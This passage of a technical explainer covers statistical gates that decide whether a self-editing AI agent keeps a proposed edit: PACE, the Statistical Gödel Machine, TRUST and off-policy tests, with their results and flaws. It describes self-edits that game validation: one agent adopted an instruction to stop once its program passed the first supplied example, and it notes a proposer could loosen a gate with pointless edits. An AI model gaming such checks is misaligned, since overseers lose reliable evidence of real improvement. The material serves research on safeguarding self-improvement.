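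At a level of 0.05, the gate accepts a candidate once the wealth reaches 20. With a stake of 0.5, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so a candidate with no losses needs eight wins. With one loss it needs ten wins, and with five losses it needs 16.

Whether the wealth tends to grow over a long test depends on its expected logarithm, because the gains and losses multiply. The expected change per decisive problem is

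q × ln 1.5 + (1 − q) × ln 0.5,

which is positive only if q is above ln 2 / ln 3, or about 63%. A candidate can be better and still fall short of this. Take an edit that raises accuracy from 60% to 62%, where the candidate alone solves 11% of problems and the incumbent alone solves 9%. It wins 55% of the decisive problems, so its wealth tends to shrink. Even with unlimited test problems, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most about 16%.

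A smaller stake would help this candidate. Expected growth is fastest at a stake of 2q − 1, which is 0.5 for a candidate that wins 75% of decisive problems but only 0.1 for one that wins 55%. At 0.1, the wealth would typically take about 600 decisive problems, or 3,000 problems altogether, to reach 20. The designers don't know q beforehand. They can split the initial wealth among several stakes, but this can also lower the power. Wu and colleagues calculated the power for a candidate that wins 55% of decisive problems when the gate checks the results after 32, 128 and 512 of them. At the 5% level, a stake of 0.2 gave 28.7% power and a mixture of six stakes gave 25.6%. No valid test on 512 such observations could exceed 73.3%, so much of the shortfall comes from the choice of test.

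The table applies all four tests to the edit that raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, with 15% wins and 5% losses. The figures are approximate.

| Test at the 5% level | Scores it can handle | Repeated looks allowed | Chance of accepting the edit on 40 problems | Problems needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | any bounded score | no | almost none | 800 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | any bounded score | no | almost none | 530 |
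| Exact binomial test | right or wrong | no | 26% | 130 |
| E-process, stake 0.5 | right or wrong | yes | 8% | up to 170, but 100 on average |

The exact test is the best choice for right-or-wrong answers if the designers know how many problems they can run. The e-process sometimes needs more problems, but it stops early when a candidate is clearly better. The stake in this example happens to be ideal, and the e-process compares much less favourably when the gains are smaller. An e-process can also handle graded scores if the gambler's winnings depend on the size of each difference.

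### PACE

The *PACE* gate uses this e-process in a self-editing loop, with a level of 0.05 and a stake of 0.5. It rejects the candidate if the 40 problems run out before the wealth reaches 20. ZayxShawn tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while a separate language model proposed the prompt edits. After each decision, an audit measured how the edit changed accuracy on 120 problems the gate had not used. An accepted edit counted as false if the audited accuracy did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

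In the planted setting, the agent's prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove, so each run included one large, known improvement among many doubtful edits. The unplanted setting had no such improvement, and the model's answers varied randomly from run to run, as they do in ordinary use. The planted results are averages of five runs per model, and the unplanted results are averages of three.

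| Setting and model size | Greedy: edits accepted per run | Greedy: share false | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: edits accepted per run | PACE: share false | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | 0% | +57 points |
| Planted, 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | 0% | +74 points |
| Unplanted, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
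| Unplanted, 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | 33% | −1 point |
| Unplanted, 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |

In every run with the planted improvement, *PACE* accepted only that edit. Greedy acceptance also took harmful edits, which made up 33% of its acceptances on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 10% on the 3-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, the final gain from greedy acceptance had a standard deviation of 30 points, against 4 for *PACE*. ZayxShawn therefore claims that *PACE* is more reliable, but not that its average gain is higher, because five runs are too few to establish the 20-point difference. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as *PACE* here, so these results support testing in general more than the e-process in particular.

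*PACE* also used about 18% fewer evaluations, for example 1,712 problems instead of 2,080 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The published algorithm can't account for the full reduction, because it stops early only when it accepts an edit, and it accepted one edit per run.

The planted gain was enormous, and modest improvements are harder for a gate to judge. ZayxShawn repeated the experiment with a milder handicap worth about 18 points. *PACE* recovered 14 of those points with no false acceptances. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

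When there was no planted improvement to find, greedy acceptance still kept rewriting the prompt, without benefit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 across runs. The middle model lost 3.1 points, which is within the noise, and the largest had no net loss. The pattern was similar on two other tasks, arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice science questions, where greedy acceptance accepted 12 to 16 edits per run and *PACE* accepted none.

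*PACE* accepted almost nothing in this setting, but that is only weak evidence that it can tell good edits from bad, because a gate that rejected everything would have done about as well. On 40 problems, the e-process is far stricter than its nominal 5%. If a useless edit produces wins on 10% of problems and losses on another 10%, the gate accepts it about 0.3% of the time, but it would also miss a ten-point improvement more than nine times in ten. An average of 0.3 accepted edits per run means one edit in three runs, and a false share of 33% averaged over those runs suggests that the audit found no gain from that edit.

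The experiments can't confirm the error rate. On each model, the five planted runs produced five acceptances, none of them false, which is compatible with a true rate of false acceptances as high as 45%. The audit labels are also uncertain for small effects, since one problem out of 120 can decide whether an edit counts as harmful. ZayxShawn used one family of models, one proposer and a loop built for the purpose, and says it argues for wider use but doesn't demonstrate it.

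The formal 5% limit covers each candidate separately, and reusing the 40 problems to develop later candidates can undermine even that.

### Testing a new policy on old records

All of these tests require running the candidate, which may be costly or dangerous if it controls a machine or a medical treatment. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, can instead test a candidate on records of what the incumbent did. In this setting, the candidate is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

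Importance sampling uses records collected under a current policy to estimate how a new one would perform. For example, a website's current policy might show visitors advertisement A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, while a new policy would show A 60% of the time and B 40%. An analyst weights each recorded visit with A by 3 (60/20) and each visit with B by 0.5 (40/80). The average of the weighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance. When a record contains a sequence of actions, its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them.

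The ratios multiply, so in long sequences a few records can dominate the estimate. Ten actions with a ratio of 3 each give a weight of 59,049. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute a lower confidence bound from such data. The method applies to outcomes that are never negative, and it caps each one after weighting. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The bound has the same form as Maurer and Pontil's, with the cap in place of the range.

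Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this bound into an acceptance rule. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It divides the records at random, with one fifth for the search and four fifths for the test.
2. It searches the first part for a single candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
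3. It computes the lower bound for that candidate from the second part.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least the required minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Because of the split, the algorithm tests only one policy, so errors from several tests can't add up. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same and that the records include the old policy's action probabilities. If the new policy would take actions that the old one never took, the estimate is too low, which may cause the algorithm to reject an improvement but not to accept a bad policy.

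The researchers tested the method on a small grid world, on Mountain Car (a standard simulated driving task) and on an advertising problem built from a large company's data. On Mountain Car, the strict bound needed about 900 recorded episodes to find an improvement. Bounds based on the t-test or on bootstrapping, which resamples the data, needed fewer, with bootstrapping needing as few as 50. But those bounds are approximate, so they can be wrong more often than the stated error rate.

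When run repeatedly, the method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never on the other two tasks, against an allowed 5%. These runs used a variant that reuses old test records, and its strict guarantee ends at the first change of policy. The guarantee also applies to each round separately. The original paper put the total error probability over k rounds at 2δ at most, which *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected to kδ.

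The method works much better for some edits to an AI agent than for others. If an edit only changes how often the agent chooses one tool over another, the agent can log the probability of each choice, and the weights stay moderate. A new prompt changes the probability of every word in the answer, so the weight for an answer of several hundred words is a product of several hundred ratios, which is usually useless. For the prompt edits in *PACE*, the practical option is to run the candidate on test problems.

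### Declining to answer

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea from low performance to any harm that a user can measure. The user supplies a measure g, which is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a limit δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

P( g(solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and the other to test every constraint, and it returns "no solution found" if the test fails. It may optimise one quantity while the test checks another, so a gain in the first can't offset harm in the second. A failed test means there was too little evidence that the candidate meets the constraints, but it doesn't show that the candidate is harmful. A self-editing agent would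 then keep its current version.

In one demonstration, the researchers used algorithms to adjust insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data. This version relied on statistical approximations, so the researchers call it "quasi-Seldonian", and they did not intend it for direct clinical use.

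## Bounding the chance that any accepted edit fails

If an agent keeps proposing edits and its gate tests each one at the 5% level, the gate will probably accept a useless edit eventually. Wu and colleagues designed the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) to limit this risk over the whole run. They published the paper in October 2025 and rewrote most of it in September 2026. An agent's designers choose an error budget δ, such as 5%, and the SGM aims to keep the familywise error rate, which is the probability of even one false acceptance in the run, at or below δ. A false acceptance here means accepting an edit that is no better than the incumbent.

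In the first version, Wu and colleagues justify this strict target by arguing that a single harmful edit can do lasting damage if it stays in the system. If a new prompt makes the agent worse at mathematics, though, anyone who notices can restore the old one in seconds. Limiting the chance of even one error is easier to defend for edits that weaken a safeguard, because they may go unnoticed for a long time.

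### The trajectory theorem

The guarantee concerns confirmation attempts, which are tests that can lead the gate to accept a candidate. Number them k = 1, 2, 3 and so on across the run, and let the history before attempt k include every earlier proposal, score and decision. The revised paper's theorem needs three conditions:

1. The test is valid given the past. Whatever the history, if the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the gate accepts it with probability at most α_k.
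2. The gate fixes the level α_k, the candidate and the incumbent before it sees any data from attempt k.
3. In every possible run, the levels satisfy α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … ≤ δ.

The probability that the gate *ever* accepts an edit that is no better is then at most δ.

The proof starts with a single attempt and a known history, so the candidate and the incumbent are fixed. If the candidate is better, accepting it is not an error. If it isn't, the first condition limits the chance of accepting it to α_k. Either way, the chance of a false acceptance at this attempt is at most α_k.

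The next step averages over all the histories that could have come before. The level may differ between histories, so the result is

P(false acceptance at attempt k) ≤ average of α_k.

The union bound then adds up the attempts:

P(any false acceptance) ≤ average of α_1 + average of α_2 + … = average of (α_1 + α_2 + …) ≤ δ.

This argument does not require the edits to be independent, because the union bound holds however the errors are related and the first condition requires a valid test after every possible history. That condition is demanding, and a test may fail it if the proposer has tuned the edit to the confirmation problems.

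The second condition requires the gate to deduct the full level from the budget for every attempt it opens, including those that fail. Suppose a gate instead looked at each p-value first, and deducted exactly that value only when it accepted an edit. Accepting a useless edit with a p-value of 0.03 would then use 0.03 of the budget, and rejected edits would use none. The recorded total would never exceed 0.05, but the gate would accept the first useless edit that reached the 5% level. Over 40 independent useless edits, the chance of that is 87%, the same as with no budget at all. The gate may use past results to set *later* levels, for instance to save some of the budget for a better proposer, provided that the total cannot exceed δ in any possible run.

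With a budget of 5%, at least 95% of runs contain no false acceptance, but an accepted edit can still have less than a 95% chance of being good. For example, if the proposer produces only useless edits, at least 95% of runs will accept none, and any edit the gate does accept is a mistake.

### When accepted edits add up to progress

Wu and colleagues add a corollary about the whole sequence of versions. Let U be a version's utility, such as its true average score. In a run with no false acceptance, each accepted candidate has a higher U than the version it replaces, and each rejection leaves U unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

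U(original) ≤ U(after attempt 1) ≤ U(after attempt 2) ≤ …

for as long as the run lasts. The agent never becomes worse than it was at any earlier point, which is more than a comparison between the first version and the last would show.

This requires three conditions that the theorem does not. The gate must compare each candidate with the version in use, the system must adopt exactly the version the gate tested, and the criterion must be strict improvement. A gate that tolerates small losses can satisfy the theorem under its own definition of error and still allow the decline from 60% to 42% in the bio-creep example.

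The utility must also stay the same throughout. Suppose the agent's designers test each month's edits on that month's requests. An edit in February may improve performance on February's requests by undoing an edit that helped in January. The gate was right to accept each edit at the time, but the two together return the agent to its original state.

Pairwise judging can cause the same problem even when the requests don't change. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers on each task, and the gate accepts a candidate that wins on most tasks. If versions A, B and C are strong on different tasks, B could beat A on two thirds of all tasks, C could beat B on two thirds, and A could beat C on two thirds. The gate could then correctly accept B, then C, then A again. Right-or-wrong scoring avoids this cycle because the share of wins minus the share of losses equals the difference in accuracy.

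Even when the corollary applies, it sets no minimum gain, so a run in which one edit raised accuracy by a hundredth of a point satisfies it.

### Dividing the error budget

The theorem leaves the designers free to divide the budget as they like. If they can name a maximum number of attempts, the simplest choice is equal shares, so 40 attempts with a budget of 0.05 get 0.00125 each. If they can't, they need levels that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. One such schedule is

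α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the intermediate terms cancel in the sum, so the first K attempts use a total of δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)]. This total never exceeds δ, however long the run is. The first attempt uses half the budget, and the first 40 use almost 98% of it.

The first version of the SGM used a harmonic schedule, in which the level is proportional to 1/k. The sum of 1/k grows without limit, so the designers must fix a maximum number of attempts B and divide by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B. The table compares the three schedules for a budget of 0.05. The number in brackets is how many decisive problems a candidate must win, with no losses, to pass the exact binomial test at that level.

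| Schedule | 1st attempt | 10th attempt | 40th attempt | 100th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares over 40 attempts | 0.00125 (10) | 0.00125 (10) | 0.00125 (10) | no budget left |
| Harmonic over 40 attempts | 0.012 (7) | 0.0012 (10) | 0.00029 (12) | no budget left |
| δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.025 (6) | 0.00045 (12) | 0.00003 (16) | 0.000005 (18) |

For comparison, a single test at the full 5% requires five straight wins. The schedule that never runs out is more lenient than equal shares for the first five attempts and stricter from the sixth, so it suits an agent whose best improvements come early. Equal shares work better if good edits are as likely at the 30th attempt as at the first and the designers are sure they will stop after 40 attempts.

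The levels fall much faster than the required evidence rises. The 100th attempt has a level 5,000 times smaller than the first, but a candidate that loses no problems needs only 12 more wins to meet it. Realistic candidates lose some problems, which makes the stricter levels much harder to reach.

An agent that has used up all 40 equal shares of its budget can't accept any more edits under the same guarantee. If its designers start again with a new budget of 0.05, the 5% limit applies to each batch of 40 attempts, and the limit for the whole history reaches 50% after ten batches.

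### Counting attempts instead of proposals

Most proposals never need a full test. The agent can screen each one on a few development problems and open a confirmation attempt only for those that look promising. If the schedule counts proposals, even the screened-out ones lower the levels of later tests. Suppose that five out of 100 proposals pass the screen and the last of them is number 100. With the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)], its test has level 0.000005 if the gate counts proposals (k = 100). If the gate counts confirmation attempts (k = 5), the level is 0.0017, more than 300 times higher.

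The first version presented this way of counting as a new method called confirm-triggered harmonic spending. The method satisfies the theorem because a proposal that fails the screen can't lead to a false acceptance, so it needs no share of the allowed error probability. The gate must decide whether to open an attempt without using the confirmation data, and it must count every attempt it opens.

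In the revision, Wu and colleagues no longer claim this as an innovation. They treat it as ordinary error spending, in which the schedule has always counted tests. A proposal that fails the screen is never tested, so it doesn't count. They credit the underlying error control to earlier statistical work on unlimited sequences of tests. In their newer simulations, standard spending and the SGM gave identical results. Counting tests works better than counting proposals under the same decreasing schedule, but it has no general advantage over other valid ways of dividing the budget.

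The experiment that originally supported the method was also unconvincing. Wu and colleagues added 4 points to the measured accuracy of candidates at the confirmation stage, to see which schedule would detect the artificial gain. With confirm-triggered spending, the gate ran confirmation tests in rounds 1, 5 and 6 and accepted the first candidate. With spending by round, it ran them in rounds 3 to 6 and accepted none. The total budget was 0.1, and the reported spending, 0.0748 and 0.0388 respectively, fits a harmonic schedule over six rounds. Under that schedule, both methods give a test in round 1 the same level, about 0.041, so the choice of method can't explain why one run accepted a candidate in that round. The runs differed in when candidates passed the screen. A fair comparison would have applied both methods to the same confirmation tests. For example, a first test in round 3 would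 have had a level of 0.041 with confirm-triggered spending and 0.014 with spending by round.

### Evidence carried over from an earlier edit

The first version also contained a more serious error, which the revision corrects without acknowledgment. The first version's main algorithm measured evidence with a betting wealth like the one in *PACE*, but it set the wealth to 1 only at the start of the run. Each new candidate's evidence therefore multiplied the wealth left by earlier candidates, and the gate accepted a candidate when the wealth reached 1/δ.

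With a budget of 0.1, the threshold is 10. Suppose a good edit brings the wealth from 1 to 12, and the gate accepts it. The next candidate does slightly worse than the incumbent, so its evidence is 0.9. The wealth is now 12 × 0.9 = 10.8, still above 10, so the gate accepts this candidate too. An edit that changed nothing would have evidence of exactly 1, leave the wealth at 12 and be certain to pass.

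The first version claimed that Ville's inequality limits the chance of any such mistake to δ. The inequality requires every bet to be fair or unfavourable, which is true only while every candidate so far has been no better than its incumbent. The condition no longer holds once a good edit has added to the total. A total above 10 is then evidence that at least one candidate in the run was better, but that candidate may not be the latest one.

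Carrying evidence over can also block good edits. If a poor candidate leaves the wealth at 0.1, the next one must multiply it by 100 to reach the threshold. The first version bet all the wealth on every observation, so on problems scored right or wrong, a single loss would reduce the wealth to zero and no later candidate could raise it again.

The algorithm could also accept a candidate if a lower confidence bound was above zero. The listing gave this bound the entire budget in every round, although the text elsewhere prescribed only a share. A second listing in the appendix also carried the wealth forward but accepted candidates only on the lower bound. The published tables list such bounds as the grounds for every decision, so there is no sign that carried-over wealth produced any of them.

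The fix is to start each attempt with a wealth of 1 and accept the candidate only if its own wealth reaches 1/α_k. Given any history, the bets on a useless candidate are then fair or unfavourable from the start, so the theorem's first condition follows from Ville's inequality. The threshold must also change, because keeping it at 10 would give every attempt a 10% level. With the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] and a budget of 0.1, the first two thresholds are 20 and 60. The candidate with evidence of 0.9 falls far short. The good edit with evidence of 12 also falls short unless it gathers more, since accepting it on that evidence would require a level of at least 0.083 for a single attempt, out of a total budget of 0.1.

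### A dispute from 2013

In 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a draft paper on research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, argued that statistics could not protect a long series of self-modifications where an error might be catastrophic. Each modification might add its own chance of disaster, however well the earlier ones had gone, and over enough modifications even a small chance from each makes disaster nearly certain. Mathematical proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, because if their axioms are true, all their conclusions are true together. The post therefore considered statistical testing unsuitable for changes to, for example, the code that represents an AI's goals.

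A commenter on the post asked why it would not be enough to show statistically that the probability of a failure is at most 10^−100. The reply was that, without special structure to exploit, this would take about 10^100 trials. The commenter answered that the number depends on the kind of guarantee, because showing with that much confidence that two averages differ by at most 0.01 takes far fewer trials.

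Both were right, but about different quantities. With about 4.6 million paired problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on an edit's average gain that is 0.01 below the measured gain and has at most a 10^−100 chance of being wrong. But sampling can't show that the edited system fails catastrophically less than once in 10^100 uses. The familywise guarantee is about average gain, while the post was concerned with catastrophic failures.

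In another part of the discussion, a commenter came close to the idea of error spending, pointing out that failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2%, even over an endless series. Someone asked in reply why they should fall like that. In an error-spending gate, they fall because the designers require stronger evidence each time. One commenter described the goal as a billion successive self-modifications without a significant independent chance of critical failure at each. Under δ/[k(k + 1)] with a budget of 0.05, the billionth attempt would be tested at a level of about 5 × 10^−20, which a candidate could meet with 65 wins and no losses.

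Satisfying the assumptions is harder than doing the arithmetic. In the same discussion, the sceptical side offered to accept a failure probability of 10^−100 from statistical techniques "whose assumptions are true", but expected that condition to be the difficult part. The objection is still valid. If each edit carries a one-in-a-million chance that a scoring bug invalidates its test, a billion edits will produce about a thousand invalid tests, and no way of dividing the error budget among the edits accounts for them.

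A commenter also suggested replacing proof with a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present one, or with a similar process whose expected value can only fall or only rise. Such a process can correlate failures, because a chance of moving away from failure balances any step towards it. Another participant gave the example of a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and dies out if that share reaches zero. If it controls 90% and its strategy never lowers the expected share, it has at least a 90% chance of surviving forever. The participant objected that this mostly restates the goal, since it doesn't explain how to find such a strategy. The commenter who proposed martingales partly agreed but thought the restatement could suggest approaches.

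An e-process uses this idea within a single test, since the expected wealth never rises when a candidate is no better. Between edits, the revised SGM makes the failure probabilities small enough that their sum is still a useful bound, rather than correlating the failures. The first version's shared wealth was in effect an attempt to run one such process through all the edits, and it failed because good edits are supposed to make the wealth grow.

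Testing can supply a martingale's guarantees even when the data are not independent draws from one fixed distribution, because an e-process allows later results to depend on earlier ones. One participant doubted this, arguing that any change of context would break the guarantees. The objection does apply when the agent's users begin to send requests unlike the test problems.

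## Bounding the share of accepted edits that fail

Under a familywise guarantee, a run with one bad edit out of 20 counts as a failure, just as a run with 20 does. Designers who can tolerate an occasional bad edit may prefer to limit the share of accepted edits that are bad. Statisticians introduced this criterion, the false discovery rate, in 1995 for researchers who test many hypotheses at once. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) adapt it to self-editing agents with a gate called TRUST, which limits what they call the false evolution rate.

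### The false evolution rate

The designers first set a tolerance ε for lost accuracy. An accepted edit counts as false if it lowers the true average score by ε or more. Over a whole run,

false evolution rate = expected value of (false accepted edits ÷ all accepted edits),

where a run that accepts nothing counts as zero.

Suppose an agent accepts 20 edits in every run, and exactly one of them is false. Its false evolution rate is 5%, but its familywise error rate is 100% because every run contains an error. A second agent also accepts 20 edits per run, but all of them are false in one run out of 20 and none are false in the other runs. Its false evolution rate and familywise error rate are both 5%. Limiting the average share of false edits therefore doesn't determine how they are spread over runs, which matters to someone who will only have one run. By Markov's inequality, half or more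 of the accepted edits can be false in at most one run in ten if the false evolution rate is 5%, and in up to six runs in ten if it is 30%.

The false evolution rate can't exceed the familywise error rate for the same definition of a false edit, because the share of a run's accepted edits that are false is zero without a false acceptance and at most 100% with one. The two rates are equal if the proposer offers only false edits. Bounding the false evolution rate, the looser criterion, therefore helps only when there are good edits to accept.

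Limiting the error rate of each test does not limit the share of accepted edits that fail. Suppose a proposer offers 90 useless edits and 10 good ones, and the gate tests each at the 5% level with 20% power. On average it accepts 4.5 useless edits and 2 good ones, so about 69% of the accepted edits are useless. ZayxShawn considered a false-discovery correction unnecessary for *PACE*, and reports that one version of the correction, which gradually discounted older decisions, was so strict that it sometimes missed the genuine improvement. This result is a good reason to worry about power, but it doesn't show that a per-test limit keeps the share of bad edits low.

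### How TRUST sets the test level

TRUST starts with a budget q, the largest false evolution rate the designers will allow, and a planned number of rounds. In each round it takes these steps:

1. A language model reads the proposed edit and the record of earlier rounds, and its assessment determines a multiplier w, which is above 1 for promising edits and below 1 for doubtful ones.
2. The gate divides w by the number of rounds left, including this one. The result, kept between a minimum and a maximum, is the fraction ρ of the remaining budget B that it may spend.
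3. With R edits accepted so far, it sets the test level to α = ρ × B × (R + 1), or to a fixed cap if that is lower.
4. It deducts α/(R + 1) from the budget, whatever the outcome of the test.
5. It runs an e-process on the validation problems and accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 1/α before the problems run out.

The table shows the calculations for three rounds of a 30-round run with a budget of 0.30. The multipliers, the outcomes and the cap of 0.05 are invented.

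| Round | Budget left | Accepted so far | Multiplier | Test level | Wealth needed | Deduction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 1 | 1/30 × 0.300 × 1 = 0.010 | 100 | 0.010 | accepted |
| 2 | 0.290 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5/29 × 0.290 × 2 = 0.010 | 100 | 0.005 | rejected |
| 3 | 0.285 | 1 | 3 | 3/28 × 0.285 × 2 = 0.061, above the cap, so 0.050 | 20 | 0.025 | accepted |

In round 2, the language model halves the spending on a doubtful edit, which cancels the benefit of the earlier acceptance. In round 3, it triples the spending on a promising one, and the cap takes effect. Round 4 would begin with a budget of 0.260 and two accepted edits, so an ordinary candidate would get a level of 0.029 and need a wealth of about 35, compared with 100 in round 1.

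The level can rise with the number of accepted edits because each further mistake then makes up a smaller share of the total. If R edits are already in place, a false acceptance adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share. It happens with probability at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1), which is exactly the deduction. The deductions never add up to more than q, and this gives the main theorem:

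false evolution rate ≤ q.

Like the trajectory theorem behind the SGM, this guarantee requires a valid test in every round, whatever happened before. It also assumes a limit on how much reusing validation problems can inflate a candidate's score. Unlike many popular methods for controlling false discoveries, it doesn't require independent rounds. It also doesn't depend on the language model's judgment, because the gate fixes the level before validation begins. A poor multiplier can cause useful edits to be rejected, but it can't break the error limit. The guarantee still holds if the designers stop the run early because of what they have seen.

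### What the tolerance does to the test

With a tolerance, TRUST's null hypothesis is that the candidate loses at least ε. The gate converts each difference D between the two scores, which lies between −1 and 1, to Y = (1 + D)/2. If the loss is exactly ε, the average of Y is p = (1 − ε)/2. Before the correction for reused problems, each result multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (Y − p)/p,

where λ is the stake. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.10, or 10 points, so p is 0.45. With a stake of 0.5, a win then multiplies the wealth by 1.61 and a loss halves it. A problem on which the versions agree multiplies it by 1.06, whereas the e-process in *PACE* ignores such ties. Ties count in the candidate's favour here because they are evidence against a 10-point loss.

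The tolerance makes the test far more lenient. The experiments average the wealth over four stakes from 0.10 to 0.75, and a candidate passes at a level of 0.01 with five wins, no losses and 35 ties. Without the tolerance it would need 11 wins. *PACE* requires eight, even at its nominally looser level of 0.05.

An edit that changes no result on 40 problems ends with a wealth of about 9.5, so it passes once the level is above roughly 0.11. With ordinary multipliers and no cap, that happens after ten acceptances. Such an edit isn't false under the definition, and accepting it raises the level for every later candidate, so a proposer could loosen the gate by submitting harmless, pointless edits. Unlike Feng and colleagues' BABR policy, which rewards only proven improvements, TRUST has only its cap and the language model's assessment to limit such edits, although the error theorem still holds.

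### The bound on final gain

A low share of false edits doesn't imply progress, so Gao and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the expected gain over the whole run:

final gain ≥ (1 − e^(−κn)) × P − S − X.

Here n is the number of validation problems per round, and κ is a positive constant. P is the expected total of the positive effects among all proposed candidates, accepted or not. S is the expected sum of losses from accepted edits, with each loss capped at the tolerance. X covers losses beyond the tolerance, with each candidate's excess loss multiplied by its test level.

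The bound assumes that the tests are valid, that the proposer almost certainly finds at least one improvement as the samples grow, that each round uses a vanishing fraction of the validation pool, and that the stakes are small. With a tolerance of 0.10, the stakes must be below 0.18, but if a test uses a mixture of stakes, only one of them has to meet this limit. The same assumptions imply that the gate eventually accepts nearly every improving candidate.

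These statements are informative only for very large samples. For a stake of 0.10, the only one in the experiments that is small enough, the formula in the proof gives a κ of about 0.00006. The factor in front of P then reaches 90% only with about 36,000 problems per round. The experiments used up to 40 per round from a pool of 200, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them, though the gate's actual power may be much higher than the proof shows.

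More data doesn't remove S either, so tolerated losses can still add up, as in the bio-creep example.

### The experiments

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on agents that edited their own reasoning rules, choice of context, memory and workflow while the underlying language model stayed fixed. The tasks came from HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles), DROP (questions about a passage that require steps such as counting) and APPS (programming problems). The agents used either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash. For each pairing of model and benchmark, the researchers ran every gate five times, with 30 rounds per run. They measured the effect of each edit on a separate set of 300 test examples.

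The baselines were greedy acceptance, *PACE* and two versions of the SGM gate, one with a Hoeffding bound and one with an empirical Bernstein bound. The table shows results averaged over the six combinations of benchmark and model. Drawdown is the largest fall from one score to a later one within a run.

| Gate | Final gain | Accepted edits that did not improve the test score | Improving candidates accepted | Drawdown |
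|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 points |
| SGM, Hoeffding | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein | 0 | none accepted | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% | 0.05 points |

TRUST had the highest average gain, 24.84 points, and kept almost all of it. Only two of its 30 runs included an accepted edit that didn't improve the test score. But it led greedy acceptance by just 1.2 points, and greedy acceptance gained more on DROP with DeepSeek and on APPS with Qwen. Nearly half of the edits greedy acceptance let through were useless or harmful, but it also accepted about half of the good ones. TRUST gained more than *PACE* in all six combinations, by 0.3 to 5.9 points, though several of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

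The gains are large partly because Gao and colleagues gave each agent a harness with deliberate weaknesses, so that there was something clear to repair. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, the agent's initial instructions were to answer with the first title in the context and ignore everything else. Agents that start from sensible instructions would have less to gain.

The 2.8% counts every accepted edit that failed to improve the test score, whereas TRUST's theorem limits only larger losses. With the settings used, a budget of 0.30 and a tolerance of 0.10, it guarantees that on average at most 30% of accepted edits lose 10 points or more. One of the paper's own examples of harm would not count towards that limit, because the loss was only about 8 points. In that example, a greedy run on APPS, the agent adopted an instruction to stop as soon as its program passed the first supplied example. Its score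 rose from 60.5% to 64.5% on 40 validation problems but fell from 75.1% to 67.0% on the 300 test problems.

### Which part of TRUST does the work

Gao and colleagues varied one setting at a time on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, again with five runs each. The tolerance mattered most.

| Tolerance | Final gain | Accepted edits that did not improve the test score | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
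| 5 points | 4.9 points | 0% | 0 |
| 10 points (default) | 11.6 points | 10% | 0.02 points |
| 15 points | 11.6 points | 58% | 5.3 points |

With a tolerance of zero, TRUST accepted no edits, as did the SGM gates in the same setting. With a tolerance of 15 points, it behaved much like greedy acceptance, under which 65% of accepted edits there were non-improving and the drawdown was 5.0 points. The useful range is narrow, and Gao and colleagues give no method for choosing the best value in advance.

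Changing the budget had less effect. A budget of 0.10 reduced the gain to 6.8 points, with no non-improving edits. A budget of 0.50 gave 11.3 points, slightly less than the default, and raised the share of non-improving edits to 18%. The default settings thus gave the best gain, or came within 0.01 points of it, on the test questions used in the main comparison. If Gao and colleagues chose the defaults after seeing these results, the comparison overstates TRUST's performance in this setting.

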